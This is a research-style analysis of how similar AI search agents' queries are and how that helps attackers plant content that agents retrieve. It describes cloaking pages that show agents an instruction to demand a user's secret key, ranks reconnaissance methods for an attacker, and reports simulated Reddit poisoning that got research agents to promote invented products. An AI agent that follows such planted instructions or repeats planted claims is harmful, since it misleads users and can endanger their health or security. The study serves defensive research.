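Like the ChatGPT prompts, the AI Mode fragments are the user's words. Google says AI Mode divides a question into subtopics and searches for them all at once, but according to Search Engine Roundtable's *PSA* (2025), Search Console doesn't show these fan-out queries. The documentation is consistent with that, since it attributes the data to the "new user query". Someone who reads "yes, pricing" in a report can't tell from it what came before in the conversation or what Google searched for in response.

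Google also hides most of the query text. On Mohanadasan's site, 57.7% of impressions over 59 days came without it. In June 2026, Google launched a separate report on AI features, which didn't list queries. In December, it began adding broad groups of queries to the report, with a rough indication of how often the site appears for each group. International Business Times' *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that a group needs more than 100 impressions to appear and that Google still withholds individual queries for privacy reasons.

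ChatGPT's normal searches may also appear in Search Console, if it uses Google the way Packer thinks. Practical Ecommerce advises site owners to look for them by length, because ChatGPT's queries average about five words, some 60% more than traditional searches. But many people also type five-word queries, so length can't identify any single query as an agent's.

### What Bing shows on purpose

Microsoft tells site owners more through a report on AI answers, which it added in February 2026 to Bing Webmaster Tools, its equivalent of Search Console. According to Microsoft's *Introducing AI Performance in Bing Webmaster Tools Public Preview*, the report covers Copilot, the AI summaries in Bing and some partners' products. It includes a sample of "grounding queries", the phrases that the AI itself used to find pages it then cited.

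Since March, Microsoft has shown site owners which of their pages the AI cited for each grounding query, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Webmaster Tools AI Performance Reports Add Grounding Queries To Pages* (2026). Microsoft's *New AI Visibility Insights in Bing Webmaster Tools* introduced citation share, the percentage of all citations in AI answers to a grounding query that go to one site. A site that receives 30 of 200 citations has a share of 15%.

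Honest publishers use these figures to decide what to write next, and so could someone who plants content. The report would show which queries lead agents to a planted page and whether the page is gaining on its competitors. It would not show whether agents believe the page, since an agent can cite a page and warn about it, as Copilot often did with Pravda sites. The report also misses agents that use the page's claims without citing it.

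A more basic limit of both Google's and Microsoft's reports is that site owners see only queries that already lead to their own pages. The reports help an attacker build on a success but not find a first target. A publisher with millions of pages, like the Pravda network, could learn a great deal from them, but someone who adds a sentence to a Reddit thread would learn nothing because the reports go to Reddit.

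### Released research logs

Researchers have also published data on what agents search for. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) analyses a log of more than 14 million real search requests. Such logs are unusual, and the more common collections of chatbot conversations typically leave out the queries the chatbot sent to a search engine.

A large log can reveal habits that a few dozen test runs would miss, such as how agents revise a query after a poor result. It is much less useful for choosing a particular target, because the searches were over long before outsiders could read them. Companies also replace their models every few months, so the agents in the log may no longer be the ones people use.

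### Recognising an agent when it visits

A website also learns something when an agent opens one of its pages. Shaked Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, describes how a site could tell agents from people. Many agents control a browser through automation software, which leaves traces, and they often connect from data centres, which is less usual for people. Some companies, including OpenAI, publish details that identify their agents. Zychlinski, who works for the software company JFrog, argues that agents are easy to recognise because their technical traits are so uniform. (This uniformity has nothing to do with how they word their searches.)

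The site can then show agents a different page from the one people see, a practice called cloaking. Criminals have long used cloaking to show security scanners a harmless page while people get the malicious one. When the target is an agent, cloaking also hides the attack from users, who will see a harmless page if they check the link under an answer.

Zychlinski tested an internal website that showed people documentation for programmers but showed agents a page demanding a secret key from the user's computer. The attack worked on the coding assistant Cursor with all three models tested: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper doesn't report the number of attempts, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed. A site could serve agents false claims in the same way, but the test page gave them an instruction, so the result doesn't show whether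 they would believe such claims.

A site owner can recognise a visiting agent without knowing what it searched for. The query goes to the search engine, and the site receives only a request for a page. If the page is about hernia surgery, the owner can guess that the user's question related to hernias, but not how the agent worded its search or which other pages it found.

Some agents never visit the sites they cite. In the October 2026 runs, the Anthropic agent could open web pages but never did. It worked from its search results, and its 18 reports still contained 961 citations. A site it cited would have been unable to recognise the agent as a visitor and show it a different page.

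### Which methods an ordinary attacker could use

The table ranks the methods by how soon they deliver information and how closely that information matches the queries other people's agents send. The ranking is a rough judgement, since nobody seems to have compared the methods directly.

| Method | Timeliness | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a visitor | 1st: immediate | 5th: shows which page the agent opened, but no query |
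| Testing the product | 2nd: within minutes, at any time | 3rd: exact queries, but for the attacker's own questions |
| Bing's grounding queries | 3rd: after agents have cited the page | 1st: agents' own phrases from real use, but only a sample and only for the owner's pages |
| Google Search Console | 4th: for most queries, after dozens of people have sent them | 4th: mostly people's own words, with nothing to mark the AI queries |
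| Released logs | 5th: long after the searches | 2nd: real queries, but from past users and possibly older agents |

An ordinary attacker would probably start with testing, because it is cheap and is the only one of these methods that can show how a current product searches for a chosen topic before the attacker has published anything. Once the attacker has pages online, Bing's report could show which ones agents cite. Recognising agents when they visit a page happens too late to help choose a query, but it is the only method that lets the attacker respond while the agent is still working.

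Luo and colleagues' C1 attacker, who doesn't know the agent's queries, seems a little weaker than a real attacker would be, because anyone who can publish a page can also run tests and learn roughly what the queries will be.

Search companies see every query in full as it arrives, and so does any intermediary that scrapes results for an AI company, as Packer pointed out. But a search company doesn't need to plant a page, because it already decides which pages the agent receives. Users have to trust it for the same reason they have to trust the company that built the agent.

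An outside attacker's test of an agent is useful only if the agent searches in much the same way for other users as it does for the attacker.

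## How similar agents' queries are

The claim that agents search alike may refer to different comparisons. Queries that agents send for the same user question are much more likely to match than queries picked at random from everything agents look up in a day, which rarely match because they are usually about different subjects. An attacker who has chosen a topic needs to know how similar the queries for the same question are, but the largest studies pool all questions together.

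### Defining uniformity

Uniformity is the chance that two queries drawn at random from a given set match. It depends on which set is used, and there are at least six reasonable choices.

| | All traffic | The same user question |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Queries that one user's agent sends on different occasions, whatever the task | Queries from two runs of one agent on one question |
| Different users | Queries from two people's agents, whatever they asked | Queries from the agents of two people who want to know the same thing, perhaps in different words |
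| Different models | Queries from, say, ChatGPT and Claude across all their users | ChatGPT's and Claude's queries for one question |

To calculate the chance of a match, square each query's share of the set and add up the squares:

match probability = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Suppose an agent answers one question ten times and sends one query each time. It sends query A five times, query B three times, and queries C and D once each. The chance that two random draws are both A is 0.5 × 0.5, and the same goes for the others, so the match probability is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.36. (This counts each run as matching itself. Comparing only different runs gives 0.29, and the gap shrinks as the number of runs grows.)

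Another measure is coverage, the share of traffic that the k most common queries account for. In the example, the most common query covers 50% of the runs and the two most common cover 80%.

One agent can have a higher match probability than another but lower coverage. If an agent sends the same query in half of its runs and a new query in each of the others, its match probability is about 25%, and its five most common queries cover little more than half of its runs. An agent that rotates evenly among five queries has a match probability of only 20%, but those queries cover all of its runs. Someone who can prepare for five queries would therefore rather target the second agent.

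What counts as a match also matters. The strictest test is identical wording. A looser one is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words two queries share by the number of different words in both. "Best broadband Leeds" and "best broadband York 2026" share two words out of five, so they score 40%. Researchers also compare meanings, by having a model turn each query into a list of numbers and calculating the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is close to 1 for queries that mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 for unrelated ones, but each model has its own scale, so scores from different studies aren't comparable. (Queries that fail all of these tests can still retrieve the same page, which is a separate matter.)

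### All traffic

The largest public record of agents' queries is the log used in *Agentic Search in the Wild*. The log contains 14.44 million requests sent to DeepResearchGym, a search service for researchers, between June and December 2025.

No single query dominated. The ten most common made up 0.59% of requests, and the hundred most common made up 1.51%. These figures put the match probability for the whole log at no more than about 1 in 7,000. A query outside the top hundred can't be more common than the average query ranked 11th to 100th, which made up about 0.01% of requests. If all the remaining queries were that common, two random draws would match about once in 10,000 tries, and the top hundred can't add much to that.

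But many queries were repeated. Of the distinct queries, 38.38% appeared once, 15.51% appeared two or three times, and the other 46% appeared at least four times. Distinct queries therefore appeared at least 2.5 times on average, so at least 60% of the requests repeated a query already in the log. Most agent queries can be repeats even when no single query makes up a noticeable share of the traffic.

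The researchers removed "outlier repetition bursts" while cleaning the log, possibly before counting, so the true amount of repetition may have been higher.

It is hard to tell whether the repeated queries came from different users or the same ones. The requests came from only 558 internet addresses, an average of about 26,000 each. That looks more like developers running experiments, which often put the same questions to an agent repeatedly, than like the public asking questions. The researchers found that fewer than 0.4% of a million sampled queries resembled those in four well-known test sets, but developers could have used many other question sets. The log also doesn't record which models sent the queries or what the users had asked.

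The researchers also compared the meanings of 100,000 randomly sampled queries. The mean cosine similarity was 0.12, far below the 0.7 that the comparison model's developers treat as a sign of related queries. This mostly shows that the clients were researching many different things. The average would be low even if every agent turned the same question into the same query, as long as users asked about enough different subjects.

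### Queries within one session

Several studies compare the queries an agent sends during a single task, and these are much more alike. *ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,482 runs of Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model built for long searches. Consecutive queries had a mean cosine similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.575 for queries further apart in the same run and 0.237 for queries from two randomly chosen runs.

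An agent that refines its searches as it goes can be expected to send similar queries in a row. *Agentic Search in the Wild* used a language model to classify about 339,000 pairs of consecutive queries, and the model labelled 32% of them near-duplicates. The share was higher when the agent was looking for a fact (34%) than when it had to compare or analyse things (18%). In fact-seeking sessions, it rose to 43% by the ninth step. The researchers suggest that these agents may have been stuck or may have been checking what they had found. The log doesn't record whether they got the right answer.

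In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found far less repetition. They gave six open-weight models the same 830 hard questions, tools and search engine. Near-identical consecutive queries made up 0% to 5% of each model's moves, and changes to a new angle made up 44% to 70%. Their test for near-duplicates was stricter, requiring at least 85% word overlap, and hard questions probably call for more changes of direction. The model that repeated itself most was also the least accurate.

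*A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) compared how often three agents repeated queries with published figures for human searchers from 2006. The agents were more likely to go back to a query from several steps earlier, while people were more likely to resubmit the query they had just sent, though in the human data this could mean only that they had clicked for more results. On one set of research questions, the rate of exact repeats within a session was 5% for agents and 12% for people.

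The agents tested were small even for open models, with three to seven billion parameters, and one of them sent only about 300 queries in total for 7,405 questions that require combining several facts. A large commercial agent may well behave differently.

These results all compare an agent's queries with its own earlier queries in the same run, so they don't measure how similar the queries are when many users ask the same thing. One user's agent may get stuck and send nearly the same query five times in a row, while another user's agent gets stuck on the same question repeating a quite different query. Both would look repetitive, but a page prepared for one agent's wording might not suit the other's.

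### Running the same question again

The most direct evidence comes from research on how companies get chatbots to cite their web pages. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent each of 651 questions about home internet in the United States to OpenAI's and Google's models 13 times over 11 days. They then compared the queries that OpenAI's model sent in different runs.

OpenAI's model sent about four queries per question. Between two runs of the same question on the same day, the queries overlapped by 2.7%. The overlap is presumably measured in whole queries rather than words, since the model kept 43% of the question's words and two runs would share many of them. If two runs of four queries have one query in common, the overlap is one in seven distinct queries, or 14%. An average of 2.7% therefore means that about one pair of runs in five had a query in common. The chance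 that a random query from one run matches a random query from the other is a little over 1%.

That is very low for the same model answering the same question on the same day. The model was GPT-5.4 nano, a small model that developers pay to use, and Chen and Koudas warn that the ChatGPT app may behave differently.

Data from chatbot apps looks similar, at least for ChatGPT. For *What AI engines actually search for*, Profound, which sells tools for tracking brands in chatbot answers, ran 10,000 prompts repeatedly on three products over 14 days in March and April 2026. The number of different queries, as a share of all queries sent, was 91% for ChatGPT, 47% for Copilot and 14% for Perplexity, an AI search engine.

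This ratio depends on how many times each prompt is run, although Profound describes it as independent of that. If an agent picks at random between two queries, two runs will contain 1.5 different queries on average, for a ratio of 75%. Fourteen runs will almost certainly contain both queries, for a ratio of 14%, even though the agent is equally predictable in both cases.

The ratios are still informative because the gaps between the products are so large. If Perplexity ran a typical prompt 14 times with one query each, a ratio of 14% would mean that it used about two different queries. For ChatGPT, 14 runs with an average of 1.7 queries would make about 24 queries, two of them repeats. The match probability would then be around 1%, close to the figure from OpenAI's small model.

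Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, used fewer prompts but many more repetitions. In July 2026 they sent 200 prompts to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each from Germany and 50 from the United States, without logging in. They recorded the queries for ChatGPT and Perplexity. Their appendix appears to show that Perplexity used the same query throughout in 298 of its 400 sets of 50 runs, and that ChatGPT did so in only two.

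Some agents word their search queries more consistently than others. For a given prompt, Perplexity's wording is close to fixed, ChatGPT's changes nearly every time, and Copilot's falls in between.

### Habits that survive the rewording

ChatGPT's queries have more in common than the 1% suggests, because an exact match requires every word to be the same. If two writers agreed on each word 80% of the time, their three-word queries would match 51% of the time and their ten-word queries only 11%. Amani and colleagues found that most agents' queries have fewer than 10 or 15 terms, compared with two to four for a typical human search. ChatGPT's queries have also grown, from an average of about six words in October 2025 to about 12 in January 2026, according to Peec AI's *ChatGPT fanout length trend*, which is based on more than 20 million queries.

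Some of the words that agents add to their queries are predictable. According to PPC Land's *What ChatGPT actually searches for*, Peec analyzed five million queries and found that ChatGPT tends to add "best", "reviews" and the current year, even when the user mentioned none of them. Chen and Koudas found that, for home internet, OpenAI's model added the year to 23% of its queries and the name of a company the user hadn't mentioned to 28%.

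The model was more likely to add the names of companies it would recommend from memory. Chen and Koudas first asked it, with search switched off, which companies it would recommend for each question. When it later searched, it included a company's name in 67% of cases if it had recommended that company and in 11% of cases if it hadn't. A model's memory is the same for every user, so two runs can have entirely different queries that still name the same company. The effect nearly vanished for a set of little-known software vendors, where the model added a company's name to only 3% of queries.

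Comparing the meanings of queries between runs would capture these habits, but none of the studies reports such a comparison. Chen and Koudas' data allow an indirect estimate. The queries from OpenAI's model had a cosine similarity of 0.66 to the user's question. If two queries differed from the question in unrelated ways, their similarity to each other would be about 0.66 × 0.66, or 0.44. The real figure is probably higher because the model has regular habits, but this is a guess.

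Agents' search habits can change suddenly, unlike human vocabulary. Peec AI found that query length grew along the same curve in Germany, Britain, Singapore, Thailand and the United States, presumably because OpenAI updated the system for everyone at once.

### How alike people's queries are

Whether 1% is low depends on how often people's queries match. UQV100, a collection of search queries that Peter Bailey and colleagues published in 2016, is a good source for this. Crowd workers read a short description of a situation, such as having a friend who is worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain, and typed what they would search for. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, count 10,835 queries from 263 workers on 100 topics, of which 5,744 were distinct after text standardisation.

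An average topic therefore had 108 queries, of which about 57 were different. With those totals, the match probability is at least about 0.9%, its value if no query appears more than twice. The real probability is higher if some wordings were popular, as they usually are. If one wording accounted for a fifth of the queries on a topic, that alone would bring the probability to about 4%.

On this evidence, two people with the same problem are roughly as likely to type the same query as two runs of ChatGPT are to send the same one, and perhaps several times more likely. The comparison is crude because the human topics were general web searches, while the ChatGPT figure comes from shopping questions. People also type shorter queries, which match more easily. Perplexity's queries, however, are clearly more uniform than the crowd workers' were.

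People often choose different words for the same thing, even when they need only one word. In a 1987 study, George Furnas and colleagues asked people to name objects and actions, and two people chose the same word for the same item less than 20% of the time.

Misspellings add variety to human queries, but agents make fewer of them. Pezzuti and colleagues ran a spellchecker over human and agent queries and found errors in about 16% of the human ones and 5% of the agents'. They also found that agents used a narrower vocabulary. Words that occurred only once made up 62% to 78% of the vocabulary in the human queries and 21% to 43% in the agents' queries. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because an agent that sends several queries about one question will naturally repeat words.

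Ma and colleagues had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek write 77,004 queries for the UQV100 topics. The models often used words that no worker had. For the mad cow topic, a person might type "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". One model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", which contains terms that person would probably learn only from the search results. The researchers' software flagged 7.4% of the meaningful concepts in the models' queries as knowledge of this kind, with at least one flag in 97 of the 100 topics. People who checked a sample using a lenient standard agreed with about two thirds of the flags. Two of the five prompts also gave the models material from relevant pages, so the 7.4% figure does not measure what models do unaided.

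Expert vocabulary could make agents' queries more or less similar. A model that always uses the official name of a disease would be more predictable than people who use five different names for it. But a model also has more terms to choose from, which could make its queries vary more.

Other comparisons of human and model-written queries have mixed results. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) concludes that language models can reproduce human query variants only "to a limited extent". According to Ma and colleagues' summary of the field, Marwah Alaofi and colleagues found that models can produce diverse queries from a description of what someone needs, but that the wording differs systematically from people's. Oleg Zendel and colleagues found that the models' queries varied more in sentence structure than people's did. But these researchers had asked the models for varied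 queries, which an agent trying to answer a question has no reason to aim for.

### Different models on the same question

The available comparisons suggest that models write queries in distinct styles, so testing one product may tell an attacker less about the others. Chen and Koudas found that, for the same questions about home internet, OpenAI's model wrote strings of keywords, while Google's wrote roughly three ordinary questions for each one. Google's queries were closer to the user's meaning, with a similarity of 0.78 compared with 0.66 for OpenAI's. Google's model added a year to only 2% of its queries and a company name to 5%.

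Profound compared each product's queries with the user's prompt and reported the overlap for the query least like the prompt. The overlap was 88% for Perplexity, 50% for Copilot and 13% for ChatGPT. Copilot turned 93% of questions beginning with "how" into bare keywords, while ChatGPT kept 31% of them in question form.

The models can also search for different things. One of the 830 questions that Liu and colleagues used describes a region through a chain of clues and asks for its bird. Kimi K2.6 worked through American states one by one until Idaho fit the clues, and answered with the mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 settled early on Uttarakhand in India, based its later searches on that, and answered with the Himalayan monal. The two models ran almost the same number of searches, 37 and 38, but few of those queries can have matched.

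The researchers chose Idaho, an extreme case, because the models disagreed. They report how each model's queries changed from step to step, but not how often two models sent the same query. Amani and colleagues could also have checked this, since they gave four companies' models the same prompts, but they focused on when and how often the models search. They conclude that no single strategy dominates. They also found that the same company's models can search differently depending on the product. Grok and DeepSeek often sent several queries at once in the donated conversations, but sent one at a time when the researchers called the models directly. Testing a model through developer tools may therefore be a poor guide to how it searches in the app that most people use.

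More research has compared models' answers than their queries, but answers are a poor substitute for queries. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues used prompts that call for a list and scored the agreement between two lists from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the top items. On average, two answers from the same product scored 0.69 and two from different products scored 0.51. For one prompt about folk sports in the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini always listed the buffalo race Kambala first, while Perplexity never mentioned it.

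In their data, two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt named the same first item 72% of the time, even though ChatGPT hardly ever settled on one query. Perplexity's queries barely changed, but its answers matched less often, at 66%. Two ChatGPT runs that used the same query and cited the same websites scored only 0.82. Evidently, whether a model repeats its searches doesn't determine whether it repeats its answers.

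Longer answers vary even more. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. Each report named about 160 entities, such as people, products and organisations, but two reports typically had about one name in eight in common. The reports agreed more on countries and hacker groups, of which there are few, than on security products, of which there are thousands. Agents' queries might likewise repeat more on subjects with only a few obvious names to search for. But the study tested one prompt on one system, and it doesn't show whether the reports differed because of the searching or the writing.

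### Different users asking the same thing

An attacker who wants to reach strangers depends on different people's agents running similar searches when those people want to know the same thing. Hardly anyone has studied how similar those searches are. Repeating one prompt doesn't measure this, because real users don't send identical prompts.

*Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025) suggests how much users' wording might differ. A model rewrote "What to do if antibiotics cause nausea" in the voices of various imagined people. A scientist asks for "coping strategies for nausea resulting from antibiotic use", and a curious child asks how to feel better "if medicine for sickness makes me throw up". These are a model's impressions of how people talk, but real users probably vary at least as much.

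An agent could remove those differences by turning all of the prompts into the same few keywords, or it could pass them on to the search engine. Perplexity keeps most of the user's words, which is probably why its queries are so stable when the prompt stays the same, but two people who phrase a question differently may well get different queries from it. ChatGPT relies less on the user's wording, so it might treat the scientist and the child more alike, but its queries vary so much from run to run that theirs would rarely match exactly anyway. Similar queries across repeated runs of the same prompt are therefore weak evidence that queries will be similar across users.

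Agents' queries also vary with the earlier conversation. In the chats that users donated to Amani and colleagues, about 30% of the terms in an agent's first queries could be traced to the user's latest message and about 80% to the conversation history (the two categories must overlap). The repeated-run studies don't capture this variety because they sent each prompt on its own.

Searches made for different users with similar requests probably share some details. Profound found that all three products almost always kept a place name, and usually kept a company name if the user mentioned only one. They often changed or dropped price limits and other conditions. So a thousand people looking for a hernia surgeon in Leeds would probably lead to a thousand searches that mention both hernias and Leeds, though perhaps very few would be identical.

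No published study seems to have directly measured whether agents make searches more uniform by rewriting people's wordings. UQV100 would make this fairly easy to test. One could give an agent each of the roughly 108 human wordings of a topic several times, then compare the match probability of the agent's queries with that of the workers' own. A higher figure for the agent would mean that rewriting makes searches more uniform. Ma and colleagues came close, but they gave their models the description of the situation rather than the workers' wordings. They also had the models try again after producing duplicates, which removed the repetition this test would need to count.

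## Different queries that lead to the same pages

Two runs of ChatGPT on the same prompt rarely send the same query, but they often cite the same websites. In tests by Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, on average 54% of the sites cited by either run appear to have been cited by both. For Perplexity, whose queries barely change, the figure was 85%.

On many topics, only a few pages suit a query well, so a search engine can return the same pages for different queries. Someone who searches for "best mexican food near Austin", "top rated tex-mex Austin" or "where do Austin locals eat tacos" will probably see some of the same Reddit threads each time. An attacker with a comment in one of those threads can reach an agent without knowing which of the three queries it sent.

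Different queries within a single run also lead to many of the same pages. The *ITER* analysis by Chen and colleagues also counted how many of the top ten results the agent had not seen before. All ten were new on the first search, 7.6 on the second and 6.6 on the third. From the eighth search onward, only 3.9 were new. More than half of the documents the agent opened reappeared in a later search, and 44% of the time they ranked first. The agent searched fixed collections of documents, where results may repeat more than they do on the web.

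Repeated results also reduce how much fan-out helps an attacker. Suppose each of an agent's ten queries has a 20% chance of returning a planted page. If the ten lists of results were independent, the page would appear at least once in 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of runs. If all ten queries returned the same list, it would appear in 20%. Real agents fall somewhere in between, so sending more queries exposes them to obscure pages less than it would if the results were independent.

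### Recurrence

Zhang and colleagues measure how dependably a page turns up with its recurrence, the share of questions in a cluster for which an agent retrieves it:

ρ_A(u; Q) = (1/|Q|) × Σ 1[u ∈ R_A(q)]

Here u is the page, A is the agent, and Q is the cluster of user questions. R_A(q) is the set of pages the agent retrieved for question q with any of its queries. The bracket is 1 if the page is in that set and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all questions in Q.

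Suppose a cluster has five questions about cancelling an internet contract. An agent retrieves Reddit thread X for questions 1, 2 and 3, and thread Y for questions 3 and 4. Thread X has a recurrence of 60% (3/5), and thread Y has 40% (2/5). Someone who adds text to both threads reaches four of the five questions, or 80% rather than 100%, because the agent retrieves both threads for question 3.

If search results didn't change, a page's recurrence would equal the exposure an attacker gets by altering it. Recurrence doesn't measure how high the page ranks or whether the agent believes it.

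The overlap in pages also depends on who wrote the questions. Ten rewordings of "how do I cancel Xfinity" should lead to much the same pages. It is more surprising, and more useful to an attacker, if ten customers with different grievances still get the same forum thread.

### Recurring pages in three research agents

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech started with 230 questions on topics that people discuss on community sites and that someone could profit from manipulating. They had GPT-5.1 reword each question ten ways and fill in details such as the city. They then randomly picked 11 clusters containing 176 questions. The topics included cancelling Comcast's Xfinity service, brunch in Detroit, which cryptocurrency to buy, and dating apps for divorced men over 50.

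Three research agents with public code answered the questions: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used Google results and had GPT-4o-mini write the reports, but STORM retrieved an average of 28 pages per question, Co-STORM 12.5 and OmniThink 6.

User-generated content, mostly from Reddit, made up 17% of the pages that Co-STORM retrieved, 19% of STORM's and 23% of OmniThink's. A page counted as recurring if an agent retrieved it for at least two questions in a cluster. STORM had recurring user-generated pages in all 11 clusters, and the other two agents had them in 10.

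A threshold of two questions is low for clusters of 11 to 33, but some pages appeared for many more. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a cluster comparing a Roomba with a Dyson.

The number of recurring user-generated pages varied widely by topic. STORM had 48 for cancelling Xfinity but only one for weight-loss supplements, and the other two agents had none for supplements. The supplement counts were presumably low because health authorities and similar publishers fill those results.

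An attacker who studies one of these agents also learns something about the others. Of the 54 pages that recurred for Co-STORM, 37 also recurred for STORM. But the two agents share a search engine and a language model, so the overlap between ChatGPT and Claude, for example, could be far smaller.

The researchers picked topics where they expected a lot of user-generated content, so the shares they found can't be generalized to all web searches. The recurrence figures are probably also high, because most of the questions in a cluster are a model's paraphrases of one another.

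### Adding a sentence to a page that already ranks

To see what an attacker could do with a recurring page, Zhang and colleagues took the user-generated page that had come up most often for each agent and cluster. They then simulated adding about 13 words to it that promoted an invented product, such as a dating app called SilverPath.

They used software between the agent and the search engine to add the sentence to the chosen page's snippet whenever that page appeared in the results, without changing any live page. Otherwise, the agent saw ordinary results. Exposure therefore depended on the agent's own searches, unlike in experiments that insert the planted text every time.

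With one page altered, Co-STORM received the planted sentence in 60.6% of runs. In 50.6% of those runs, its report mentioned the invented product:

60.6% × 50.6% ≈ 30.7%

The table gives the results for all three agents, with one page altered and with three.

| Agent | Pages altered | Exposure | Mentions among exposed runs | Mentions among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 1 | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
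| Co-STORM | 3 | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| STORM | 1 | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | 3 | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink | 1 | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink | 3 | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |

The 38–51% range in the paper's abstract is the share of exposed runs that mention the product, although the abstract describes it as the share of reports that cite the planted text. With one page altered, 22–37% of all reports mentioned the product.

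Altering three pages didn't triple exposure, for the same reason that threads X and Y reached only 80% of the questions in the example. The two extra pages raised Co-STORM's exposure by less than six percentage points. The researchers also added the text to every page the agent retrieved from one subreddit (a Reddit community). This raised exposure to 90.3% for STORM and 86.4% for OmniThink, but OmniThink mentioned the product in only 20% of runs, fewer than when they altered a single page.

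Even the 22–37% may be too high for the full set of 176 questions, because the researchers seem to have left out questions for which there was little or nothing to alter. If each question had one run, Co-STORM's 60.6% exposure rate doesn't match any whole number of runs out of 176, but its figures fit 77 exposures and 39 mentions in 127 runs. STORM's figures fit 143 runs, which is exactly how many questions remain without the two supplement clusters. If none of the missing runs would have had any exposure, about 22% of Co-STORM reports and 30% of STORM reports would mention the product.

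Exposure was low in the supplement clusters. Neither STORM nor Co-STORM received the planted text for questions about building muscle. OmniThink received it for some of those questions but never mentioned the product. No agent received it for questions about losing weight.

More surprisingly, OmniThink had no exposure in the cluster comparing the Roomba with the Dyson, even though one video had come up for all 11 questions. The paper doesn't explain this. Google's results may have changed between the measurement and the attack. If so, a page that comes up for every question one week can be useless as a target soon after. The researchers say they didn't study how stable the results are over time.

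### How realistic the simulation is

The main test assumes that the planted sentence appears in the snippet. An attacker who comments on a Reddit thread can't choose which part of the thread Google shows in the snippet, and a typical snippet in the study had only about 25 words, so many real comments would never appear there. An agent that reads only snippets would then retrieve the page with the comment without receiving the planted text.

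Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that avoids this problem. They gave the agents full Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, and added a planted passage of about 130 words to the end of three threads per cluster. Exposure ranged from 36% for Co-STORM to 76% for STORM, and between 30% and 53% of exposed runs mentioned the product. Overall, 18–31% of reports mentioned it, even though the planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved.

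That is probably the better guide to an agent that can open Reddit threads. The end of a thread is also a poor place for an attacker to plant a comment, because some of the agents truncate long text. A comment with many upvotes would appear nearer the top.

In other ways, the simulation favored the attacker. The researchers chose pages that the agents had retrieved for the same questions used in the test, and the model that wrote the planted text was given most of those questions. An outsider could imitate both steps by running an agent on likely questions, but real users would ask somewhat different ones. The claim that the attacker needs to know neither the user's question nor the agent's queries is fair as far as exact wording goes, but the simulated attacker still had a very good idea of what people would ask.

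The topic affected adoption as well as exposure. Depending on the agent, between 45% and 100% of exposed runs mentioned the invented product when it was a roadside assistance service, compared with 0% to 30% when it was a cryptocurrency. The researchers guess that a model treats an unknown coin as less credible than an unknown towing company. All of these figures depend on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model might respond differently to the same text.

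### Questions that vary more

For a later test, Zhang and colleagues collected posts from Reddit communities about supplements in which someone was deciding whether to take something. They kept posts about compounds with little good evidence behind them, such as research peptides. GPT-4o-mini turned each post into a question for a research agent. After removing near-duplicates, they had 460 questions.

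Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 of these questions (21.5%) and mentioned the invented compound in 46 of its reports (10%).

Exposure fell by almost two thirds, from 60.6% in Co-STORM's main test to 21.5%. The share of exposed runs that mentioned the product hardly changed, going from 50.6% to 46.5%. More varied questions made the agent less likely to see the text, but seem to have had little effect on whether it mentioned the product after seeing it. One would expect this if the high exposure in the main test came partly from paraphrasing.

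The 21.5% could itself be an overestimate, because the questions came from Reddit posts and a search based on one of them may be unusually likely to lead back to Reddit. Reputable sites also rarely cover the compounds involved. That might explain why the attack did better here than in the two ordinary supplement clusters, even though these questions had less in common.

Even one report in ten could be very profitable for an attacker who wants to sell an unapproved drug. For the user, a recommendation to inject something that doesn't exist, or that exists only because a scammer is selling it, is more serious than a recommendation for a bad restaurant.

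### Which sites commercial agents draw on

Nobody has tested this attack on a commercial agent from beginning to end. Zhang and colleagues couldn't intercept the searches that OpenAI's and Google's research agents make on the companies' servers, and they considered it unethical to plant false text on the live web. Instead, they ran the 176 questions through both products and looked at the citations.

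Google's Gemini Deep Research cited user-generated content in 623 of its 5,157 citations (12.1%). In every cluster of questions, it cited some user-generated pages repeatedly. A YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity received 19 citations in one cluster of 33 questions.

OpenAI's agent cited user-generated content three times out of 748, or 0.4%. It may have avoided such pages or read them without citing them, and outsiders can't tell which from the citations alone. The version tested ran on o4-mini, so the agent's behavior may have changed since.

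Zhang and colleagues also mention Riku Mochizuki and colleagues, who found that outsiders could easily modify between 7% and 30% of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Those sources include sites other than Reddit and YouTube.

Amani and colleagues analysed donated conversations that include the search results. Ten websites supplied 21.3% of the results ChatGPT received and 32.3% of those Grok received, with Reddit and YouTube at the top for both.

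Heavy reliance on one site is a weaker pattern than repeated retrieval of the same page. Reddit has so many threads that two agents can both rely on it without ever retrieving the same one. If agents rely heavily on Reddit, a thread that suits an attacker probably exists, but the attacker still has to find it.

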